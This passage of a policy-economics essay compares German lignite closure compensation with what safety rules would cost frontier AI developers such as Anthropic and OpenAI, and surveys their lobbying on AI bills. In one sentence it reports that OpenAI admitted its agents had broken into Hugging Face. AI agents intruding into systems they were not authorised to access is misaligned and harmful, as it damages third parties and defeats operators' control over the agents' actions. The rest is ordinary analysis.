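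RWE and LEAG had also found business to replace coal. *Neue Kraftwerksausschreibung* (Hansen, 2026) reports that they won ten of the eleven contracts in Germany's first tender for subsidised gas plants. The eleven contracts are worth about €12 billion over 15 years, before deducting the cost of building and running the plants. LEAG plans to build on its old coal sites. In November the economy ministry tightened the rules for converting coal plants to gas so that owners would not close coal plants early to collect the subsidy.

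### Paying for plants that might have closed anyway

The environmental law group ClientEarth and the energy company Green Planet Energy argued that the government was paying RWE for closures that would have happened anyway. Carbon allowances cost an average of €25 a tonne in 2020 and €81 in 2022, and lignite plants need more of them per unit of electricity than their competitors.

Suppose a plant emits one tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, sells each megawatt-hour for €60 and has other running costs of €15. With carbon at €25 a tonne, it earns €20 per megawatt-hour. At €50 it loses €5, and the owner would close it without compensation. In practice, a higher carbon price also raises electricity prices, which would reduce the loss. RWE replied that its plants were cheap to run and highly competitive while gas was expensive. This argument was convincing for 2022 but much less so for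 the 2030s, especially after RWE had given up those years of operation without asking for more money.

Critics also pointed out that most of the plants had already recovered their construction costs. In 2018 the German parliament's research service concluded that the government could in principle close such plants without compensation. Whether a plant has recovered its costs matters for what its owners deserve, but less for how hard they will fight closure, since even a plant with no book value can earn profits they want to protect. A government that pays only what the law requires may save money but still face their opposition.

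### The reward for holding out

Two local energy companies told the Commission that the prospect of payment had kept lignite plants running that would otherwise have closed. An owner gets nothing for closing a failing plant today but may be paid by the government to close it later. After Germany paid for its reserve in 2015, lignite owners had good reason to expect another offer.

The usual defence of compensation is that delay is expensive too. Germany estimated that its agreement with RWE would prevent 51 million tonnes of emissions. That works out at about €51 a tonne, less than the price of an emissions allowance in 2022. But the emissions estimate is very rough because it leaves out several plants and ignores emissions from whatever replaces them, and Germany warned against using it to calculate a cost per tonne. The hard-coal auctions are a better way to discourage holding out, because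 they gave owners a reason to accept early. But a deadline works only if owners believe that the government will stop paying when it arrives.

### Workers and regions

A miner's skills and a house in a mining town can be as specific to coal as a power plant, and compensating the company doesn't protect the value of either. About 7,500 jobs at RWE's power subsidiary depended on lignite. LEAG's works council and an association of Lusatian municipalities made submissions to the Commission's investigation. If only shareholders are compensated, workers and local politicians still have a reason to resist, and they may have more influence over a government than shareholders do.

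Part of LEAG's money is meant to help employees move to new work, which partly answers this objection. But compensation can leave out the people with the strongest claim to it. In Colgan, Green and Hale's British example, Parliament paid the slave owners and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

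## Frontier AI developers: which of their assets safety rules would threaten

Germany could use the age, output and running costs of RWE's power plants to estimate what the company would lose. This is much harder for a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, because most of what its investors have paid for does not exist yet.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented developer because it published a prospectus before going public in November 2026. The sale valued it at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Yet it was roughly breaking even, with a third-quarter operating margin of minus 3%, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic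 Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Anthropic's cash gives a rough idea of how much of the $1.1 trillion is expectation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's cash and short-term investments at $131.7 billion at the end of June. The company sold 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026) and placed another $26 billion of shares with business partners. After fees and spending, it should have about $230 billion.

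The existing business also has value. At the end of October, Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year (an unaudited figure, scaled up from recent sales). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar after paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing. If Anthropic stopped developing models and this income fell steadily to nothing over five years, the income would be worth about $130 billion at a 10% discount rate. That estimate is high because it leaves out most salaries and the computing capacity Anthropic has already promised to buy. The other $740 billion, about two-thirds of the company's value, is expected growth.

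### What a developer owns and has promised to buy

| Asset | Next best use | What the developer would recover |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Anything | All of it |
| Chips | Running permitted models or other companies' work | Most, unless the rule binds every developer |
| Data-centre sites and power | Ordinary cloud computing, factories, the grid | A good part |
| Long-term computing contracts | Subletting, where the contract allows it | Possibly less than nothing |
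| A trained model | Internal work, sale to vetted customers | Little, if a rule bars all use |
| Staff | Rival developers, other software companies | Little, because people take their skills with them |
| Customers | Older or permitted models | Depends on what rivals may sell |
| Expected growth | None | Nothing |

Chips built for AI are barely specific to any one model. A processor that trained last year's Claude can run this year's, or another company's chatbot, so a rule against a single model would leave chips with nearly all their value. A strict limit on all large-scale AI would threaten that value, because every owner would try to sell the same hardware at once. The main markets outside AI, scientific computing and graphics, are far too small to absorb what AI companies have ordered.

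Chips also lose value quickly even without a safety rule, because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. An oil company can leave its oil in the ground for three years and hope for a better price, but chips left unused for that long would lose value as newer ones came out.

Buildings and power connections last much longer. Utilities can be slow to connect large new sites, so a developer should be able to sell an existing connection, even to a buyer with no interest in AI. Generators can be moved, and any factory short of power could use them. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to $3.4 billion of commitments for gas-fired generators, according to Observer, but Reuters could not verify the report.

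Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity, so its exposure to hardware is mainly through contracts. By November it had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due by September 2027. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that more than $450 billion falls due by 2030 and about as much again by 2045. Anthropic cannot simply cancel most of these commitments. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report on an earlier total of $518 billion, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

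A contract for computing capacity can turn from an asset into a liability. Suppose a developer has promised to pay $10 billion a year for capacity that earns it $12 billion, so the contract is worth $2 billion a year. If a rule forces the developer to sublet the capacity for $7 billion, the contract instead costs it $3 billion a year. The developer has lost $5 billion a year on a contract that was worth $2 billion, a specificity of 250%. Coal mines have the same problem when closure brings forward their clean-up costs.

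Anthropic has committed to buying billions of dollars of compute, but its customers have made no matching commitment. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business. If a rule kept Anthropic's best model off the market while rivals sold theirs, customers could switch within weeks.

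A trained model is the asset a safety rule is most likely to target directly. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and it can't recover that money by reselling the computing time. A model barred from general release still has some salvage value, because the developer can use it for its own programming and research, train smaller models on its output, or sell it to a few trusted buyers. Anthropic already does the last of these voluntarily. It lets only vetted organisations use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is a variant of the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2.

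But models also lose value as newer ones appear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. If a model would lead the market for six months, a three-month delay can take away half of that time.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September and yearly revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee. These employees could find other work more easily than a lignite miner could, at least if a safety rule restricted only Anthropic. But the rule could still reduce the value of their shares in the company.

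A company's future growth cannot be put to another use. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, treats recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. A rule against it would leave Anthropic's chips, staff and current models untouched but could still destroy much of the company's value.

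### Safety rules in order of what they destroy

The cheapest rules cost a developer only staff time and fees. In December the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If audits occupied 100 employees at $1 million each, they would cost $100 million a year. Continued forever, that cost has a present value of $1 billion at a 10% discount rate, or about 0.1% of Anthropic's value.

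Tests before release are more expensive because they delay it. Pushing $740 billion of expected growth back by one month costs about $6 billion at the same discount rate. The developer loses that month only once, rather than with every new model, as long as it can train the next model while inspectors test the previous one.

It is hard to say how much liability threatens developers. A 1% chance each year of a $100 billion court judgment costs $1 billion a year on average, or $10 billion in present value. The average doesn't show the small chance of ruin, but shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and the courts' treatment of Innospec suggests that a company unable to pay may be ordered to pay less.

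Governments are also considering rules that would keep models off the market. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would let a new regulator block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. California's proposals include emergency shutdowns. At its October sales rate, Anthropic would lose $222 million in revenue for each day that all its models were shut down.

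| Rule | What it takes away | Loss for a developer worth $1.1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time, some trade secrets | Less than 0.1% |
| Outside audits | Salaries and fees | About 0.1% |
| Fine of 3% of revenue | Cash | 0.01–0.2% |
| One month of tests before release | Time | 0.5% |
| Liability for accidents | Damages | 0.9% on average, with a small chance of ruin |
| Six-month bar on releasing a new model | Time, and customers if rivals are free to release | 3% or more |
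| Six-month pause in training | Time for this model and later ones | 3% or more |
| Permanent limit on computing | Most expected growth | Up to 67% |

These percentages are calculated from invented inputs, and a rule's rank can change with how long it lasts. For example, a one-week pause in training would cost less than a year of tests. Still, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is so large that "AI regulation" is too broad a category for predicting a developer's stance. The hypothesis predicts little resistance to the rules at the top and desperate resistance to those at the bottom.

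The cost of a safety rule to a developer also depends on whether the rule binds its rivals. A six-month delay for everyone would cost Anthropic about $34 billion, because its growth would only be postponed. If the delay applied to Anthropic alone, it could fall behind its rivals and lose far more. DuPont raised the same objection to an American limit on CFCs that did not apply to European producers.

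### A fine, an idle cluster and a barred model

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A 3% fine on that amount would be $2.1 billion, or 0.15% of the $1.4 trillion valuation it was then seeking.

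Both numbers now look too high. OpenAI settled for a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The two revenue figures are hard to reconcile, and neither comes from published accounts. If annual revenue is $40 billion, the fine would be $1.2 billion, or about 0.1% of the company's value. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the quarter was $10.9 billion, so it was losing the equivalent of the fine about every ten days.

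Basing the fine on the previous year's revenue also helps companies that are growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.58 billion, which would make its maximum fine in 2026 $137 million, or 0.01% of its value. If the fine were based on its October sales rate, the maximum would be $2.4 billion. The Commission's power to order a model off the European market is a much greater threat to either company than the fine.

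A cluster of chips that sits idle for long enough costs a developer more than a fine. If a developer writes off a $10 billion cluster evenly over five years, the cluster loses $167 million of book value for each month it is unused. A year unused would cost $2 billion, or less than 0.2% of Anthropic's value.

Writing off the same amount each year is simple but not very realistic, since chips lose value fastest when they are new. If the cluster instead loses 35% of its remaining value each year, an idle month costs about $290 million in the first year and $50 million in the fifth. A rule that takes effect just after a large purchase therefore strands much more value than the same rule would a few years later. The true cost of an idle month also depends on what the chips would have earned, minus the cost of the electricity they would have used. This amount could be higher or lower than the fall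 in their book value.

Under its largest contracts, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If that capacity stood idle for six months, Anthropic would still owe about $18.6 billion, or 1.7% of its value.

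A pause in training would probably not leave computing capacity idle. Anthropic treats its capacity as a single resource for training, research and customers, and it told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than it could supply. If it stopped training, it could use the chips to serve them. Training chips therefore have low specificity, at least when one company pauses alone.

If every developer paused, there would be far more computing capacity for sale. Serving customers, including free users, took up at most about a third of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, so moving the rest to serving customers could roughly triple the supply. If customers bought all of it at half the current price, revenue would rise by 50%. At a quarter of the current price, revenue would fall by 25%. Nobody knows which outcome is closer because there has never been a general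 pause.

For a bar on releasing a model, the loss depends mainly on how much expected growth goes with it:

| Share of Anthropic's expected growth lost | Loss | Share of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $37 billion | 3% |
| 25% | $185 billion | 17% |
| 50% | $370 billion | 34% |
| 100% | $740 billion | 67% |

A bar that lasts only until the developer fixes a specific fault belongs near the top of this table, as does one that allows sales to vetted organisations, if those organisations would have paid the most anyway. A permanent bar belongs lower, because a regulator that rejects one model for being too capable will presumably reject every stronger model after it. Even then, Anthropic could keep finding new customers for the models it already sells, so it might lose half its expected growth rather than all of it.

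(Using the $1.5 trillion valuation would raise the estimate of expected growth to $1.14 trillion, or 76% of the company. A lower valuation would reduce it. The share price is itself a guess about future rules, so investors who already expect a strict rule have subtracted some of its cost.)

### Anthropic and OpenAI compared with Google, Meta and Microsoft

Anthropic and OpenAI sell to many industries, but they are single-line firms because everything they sell depends on the same few models. Anthropic is in a better position than Octel was, because its main product is growing and it has enough cash to cover the next year's computing bills about three times over. That is enough to survive a long delay. But Anthropic can't use the cash to replace its main business, as Ethyl did, without giving up the growth that investors bought its shares for.

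The people who control Anthropic also have large personal stakes in its value. Each of its seven founders planned to sell about $260 million of shares in the public offering and keep more than $18 billion worth, and together they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. However, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects, and a trust with no financial interests will generally elect most of the board. It is unclear how much these arrangements would matter in a fight over a rule that threatened two-thirds of the company.

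Google, Meta and Microsoft earn most of their money from advertising, office software and cloud computing. These businesses would survive a rule that destroyed the value of the companies' frontier models. If resistance depended only on exposure, the three companies would resist safety rules less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

The amount they are spending may change this. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up 77% on the year before. Not all of it is for AI, but data centres account for most of the increase. A company worth $3 trillion that spent $180 billion a year on AI hardware and wrote it off over five years would have $432 billion of hardware on its books just after the third year's purchases, or 14% of its value. That is seven times the share of DuPont's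 sales that came from CFCs, but far below an oil company's dependence on its reserves.

Much of this hardware would keep its value under a rule aimed at frontier models, since cloud companies can rent it to customers who run smaller ones. Its short life also makes it easier for companies to pull back. If the company in the example stopped buying, its AI hardware would be fully depreciated within five years, while an oil company with 40 years of reserves could not run down its assets that quickly.

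AI is more of a core asset for these companies because it could replace their older products. People who ask a chatbot a question may not use a search engine, and Google would lose the advertising revenue. A rule that restricted only Google's models could therefore threaten its search business as well as its AI business. But a rule that slowed every developer would also slow the loss of search users to chatbots. A diversified company therefore has less to lose from a general rule than its AI spending suggests, and may gain from one.

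### Lenders, landlords and chip makers

Three of these diversified companies also make money from Anthropic, which has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. Google also competes with Anthropic and owns some of its shares. If a regulator blocked a Claude model, Google might win customers for its own models and would still collect rent from Anthropic for chips, but its Anthropic shares would probably fall. A rule that blocked every frontier model would threaten Google's model sales, its chip rent and the value of its shares in Anthropic.

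Suppliers have financed part of their own sales. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report in Fortune, lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were also among the partners in the $26 billion share placement. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports a European Central Bank warning that such circular links make AI debt harder to understand. The links also make suppliers less diversified than they look, because Broadcom, for example, could lose a customer, a loan and an investment at once if Anthropic cannot pay.

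Ordinary lenders should care much less than shareholders about a release ban, because they gain nothing from the growth it would destroy. They are also better protected. If a developer worth $1.1 trillion owes $100 billion, its value can fall by 90% before lenders lose anything. They should therefore welcome rules that make a disaster less likely. But Anthropic has promised to pay far more than $100 billion for computing, and creditors would compete for the same money. Rating agencies already put its bonds one notch below investment grade. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that Anthropic warned of possible defaults if growth slowed while its computing costs stayed fixed.

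Small cloud companies may be more exposed than the developers. Nscale and Lambda, which rent out Nvidia chips, have contracts with Anthropic worth up to $86 billion combined. They have few of the other businesses that Amazon or Microsoft could fall back on. If Anthropic alone were in trouble, they could rent their chips to other customers, but a limit on computing would affect those customers too.

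Chip makers have the most to lose from a limit on computing. Nvidia would not bear the loss on chips it has already sold, but its value depends on future orders, which a cap would cut first. A release ban would affect Nvidia only gradually, as developers revised their plans. If companies lobby according to what they stand to lose, chip makers and small cloud companies will probably focus on limits to computing and data centres, while developers will probably worry at least as much about bans on particular models.

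Limits on new data centres can also help some owners. Several American localities put such limits to a vote in November 2026. A company that has bought land for a data centre and can't get permission to build may find the land is worth less than it paid. But owners of existing data centres nearby can charge more, as CFC producers could when governments capped their output.

### How a rule could raise a developer's value

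A safety rule can protect the assets it restricts. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an AI accident so serious that it would halve Anthropic's value. The expected loss is $11 billion a year. A month of tests that halved the chance would save $5.5 billion a year, and would repay its $6 billion cost in a little over a year. (The 2% and the effect of testing are both invented, and a company could reasonably put either of them much lower.)

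Anthropic could run such tests without a rule, but it could not make its rivals run them. An accident at one company might lead governments to restrict them all, and customers may not distinguish carefully between developers' models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that other developers may not take similar precautions. A careful developer therefore has a financial reason to want a rule that binds careless ones. Like DuPont in 1986, it may also accept a rule now to avoid a stricter one later, in this case after an accident.

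A general pause in training stronger models might even raise profits for a while. Anthropic's computing for training, research and internal use cost more than a third of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and it has to keep spending partly because its rivals do. Under a pause, each company could save much of this money without losing customers to the others. The saving would last only as long as every serious competitor obeyed the rule. Amodei puts Chinese developers no more than six to twelve months behind American ones in most cases, so American companies would soon lose customers if the pause left Chinese developers out. Shareholders who had paid for rapid growth would also be unhappy with steady profits from 2026 models.

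AI developers are less certain than DuPont was to gain replacement business from regulation. Safety rules could increase demand for testing services, security tools and models that customers can trust with sensitive work, and a developer with a good safety record might win that business. But a safer model has to compete with every other permitted model, so developers may find it hard to charge much more for it, whereas DuPont could expect much higher prices for its CFC substitutes.

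Share prices give one piece of evidence that investors do not treat every delay as a loss. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. On the assumptions above, the delay should have cost the company about $8 billion, but its shares rose 15.9% that day, adding roughly $190 billion to its value. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, connects the rise to the announcement.

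Investors may have thought the delay made an accident less likely, that rivals would slow down too, or that it showed Anthropic felt secure in its lead. But the shares had been trading for only eleven days, so there was little record of how they normally moved, and Amodei had published a long essay on regulation at the same time. A gain of $190 billion from a six-week delay is also too large for any one of these explanations to be very convincing.

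The wider fall in technology shares that month is just as hard to interpret. The seven largest American technology companies lost more than $4 trillion in value over about six weeks. Steve Sostick, an analyst at Interactive Brokers, partly blamed the midterm elections and the votes on data centres, but investors were also worried about debt and the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive. Repeating Meng's Waxman-Markey calculation for an AI bill would require betting odds like the ones he used and a longer record of Anthropic's share price.

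## Frontier AI developers: which rules they have supported and opposed

The developers' letters, endorsements and political donations go back much further than Anthropic's share price. The hypothesis's predictions about them depend on what drives resistance to regulation.

If a developer's resistance depends on how much of its business the rules affect, Anthropic and OpenAI should resist safety rules more than Google and Meta. If it depends on the type of rule, every developer should accept disclosure and audits but oppose rules that keep models off the market. If it depends on competition, each developer should favour rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Companies that publish their models' weights (the numbers that let anyone run a copy) should then object much more to any duty to monitor or switch off a model after release than companies that keep their models on their own servers.

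### California's two attempts, and the laws that followed

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, threatened developers' main asset, their models, more directly than later state laws did. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down completely, and could not have released any that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

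OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments in July and got many of them, including one that weakened the state's power to act before any harm had happened. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

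Anthropic and OpenAI had similar kinds of assets but took different sides, with OpenAI on the same side as Google, so exposure can't explain the split. Anthropic's support partly fits the prediction about types of rule, because it came only after amendments had made the bill cheaper to comply with.

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which left out his earlier bill's shutdown requirement and ban on unsafe releases. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it, and Meta called it a positive step.

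In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI had committed to work with the relevant agency and had signed the code, so it would probably have counted as compliant from the start. Its announcement did not name SB 53. A year later, the company's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, which overstates the support expressed in the letter.

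The European code of July 2025 sets out how a developer can meet the AI Act's duties on safety, copyright and transparency. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show that it complies in some other way. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. Illinois' SB 315 adds mandatory third-party audits, and OpenAI's support for the bill surprised some of the company's critics. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reports that one of them, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, was pleased.

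| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Cautious support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | Musk in favour |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025, failed) | Opposed | Wanted federal rules instead of state ones | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it | |
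| California SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Asked for an alternative way to comply, later claimed support | | Called it a positive step | |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Supported | Supported | | | |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | | Supported | | | |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, on auditors (2026) | | Endorsed after they had passed | | | |
| White House accord (2026, voluntary) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

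A company with a blank cell may still have had an opinion, because companies can leave the arguing to a trade association or to a government that already agrees with them.

### Whether states may regulate at all

A proposal that reached the Senate in 2025 would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years without creating a federal safety law to replace theirs. That would have been close to having no rules, rather than replacing fifty sets of rules with one. The Financial Times reported that June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing for the proposal. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against it in the New York Times. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

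The dispute over the ban is the clearest case of a single-line developer defending regulation that diversified companies wanted to stop. The ban would have protected all of them from future rules, including strict ones, so more was potentially at stake than with SB 53.

The diversified companies also had help from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon. In 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. The association says that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, an estimate that rests on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI. Its campaign fits the earlier prediction that diversified firms resist regulation more readily when they don't have to do so under their own names. But it is weak evidence of any one member's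 position, because members of an association often disagree.

In Utah, an AI bill failed without developers needing to oppose it in public. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the Republican-sponsored bill, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". Lobbying records would show little industry resistance to such a bill, even if companies opposed it.

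xAI went to court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the law with a milder one before any judge ruled. The original dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk had backed a bill about catastrophes and his company sued over one about discrimination, so "for or against regulation" describes xAI badly.

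OpenAI changed its approach when Congress failed to act. Lehane began lobbying for similar laws in one state after another, hoping Congress would eventually copy them, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism". The laws he favours are generally more permissive than safety advocates want, according to *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, and would give the company a stable legal framework. DuPont had similar reasons for preferring one worldwide limit on CFCs to a separate American one.

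The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. In return, states could not add new duties in those areas. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Representative Sam Liccardo, who said that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. In September, OpenAI endorsed the bill's compulsory audits but not the whole bill (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

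After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, Trahan narrowed her proposal so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that her new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Developers that accepted the bill to escape stricter state laws would get much less from this version. Developers' responses should help to show whether they wanted the audits or the override.

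### OpenAI's reversal in September 2026

In 2023 the leading AI companies were asking governments to regulate them. Axios (2025) found that by March 2025 they were emphasising growth and beating China instead. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI changed course again and called for compulsory national safety rules, including common tests, independent assessment, better security and incident reports. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned in December.

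OpenAI's dependence on its models hardly changed over those three years, so it cannot explain the swings in the company's position on regulation. The swings follow politics and events much more closely. Donald Trump's administration opposed new rules in 2025, and by September 2026 OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent assessors, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. The other two cover chatbots used by children and screening of synthetic DNA orders. OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of the four, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Lehane wrote only that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and that a recent jump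 in capabilities had made it reconsider.

OpenAI gave up very little by making these endorsements. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that all four bills had already passed the legislature and that Newsom signed the two on auditors that day. The DNA bill imposes duties on companies that make DNA or the equipment to make it.

The federal proposals could cost more, but how much more is unclear. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique of OpenAI's plan for federal rules, pointed out that the plan does not define "severe risk", the term that determines when its provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability apply. A federal agency would develop the missing tests later with the companies it was measuring. A developer can safely support a rule like this and then argue for a narrow definition.

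OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about what Congress should do. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes OpenAI as the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

### The suspension Anthropic did not choose

In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The order is the closest thing to a natural test of how a developer responds to losing the use of its main asset. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a standoff that ended when the government lifted the controls.

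That October, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results and submit to outside evaluators. It would also let the government block a model, but only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, with over 50 deaths or serious injuries or losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

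Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. No other department or official could halt a model's development, release or internal use. An order like the one in June would probably be illegal.

The draft gives the government a new power over models compared with having no law, but it takes away a power the government used in June. Anthropic accepts every rule that would cost it little and makes the costly one slow and difficult to use, as the prediction about types of rule implies. However, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the draft puts into law a framework the company had published earlier in the year, so it may not be a response to the suspension. There are also good reasons, apart from money, to want a judge involved. The Trump administration had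 barred Anthropic from Pentagon work in February, and any company might worry about an official with a grudge.

Anthropic's proposed federal AI safety law would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* finds this inconsistent with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". The two positions are consistent, however, if the proposed law is strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

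### Money in the midterm elections

Election spending is a better measure than endorsements of how hard developers push for or against regulation. Two networks of political committees spent most of the AI-related money in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, and Public First wanted stricter rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
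| Named donors | Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each | Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, reports that Leading the Future's donors also include the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the search company Perplexity, which gave $100,000. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported Amodei's gift in July.

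*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. Reuters reported a gift of $20 million in July. Calling the $63 million Anthropic's campaign money would therefore be wrong, though a group whose other costs are covered can spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

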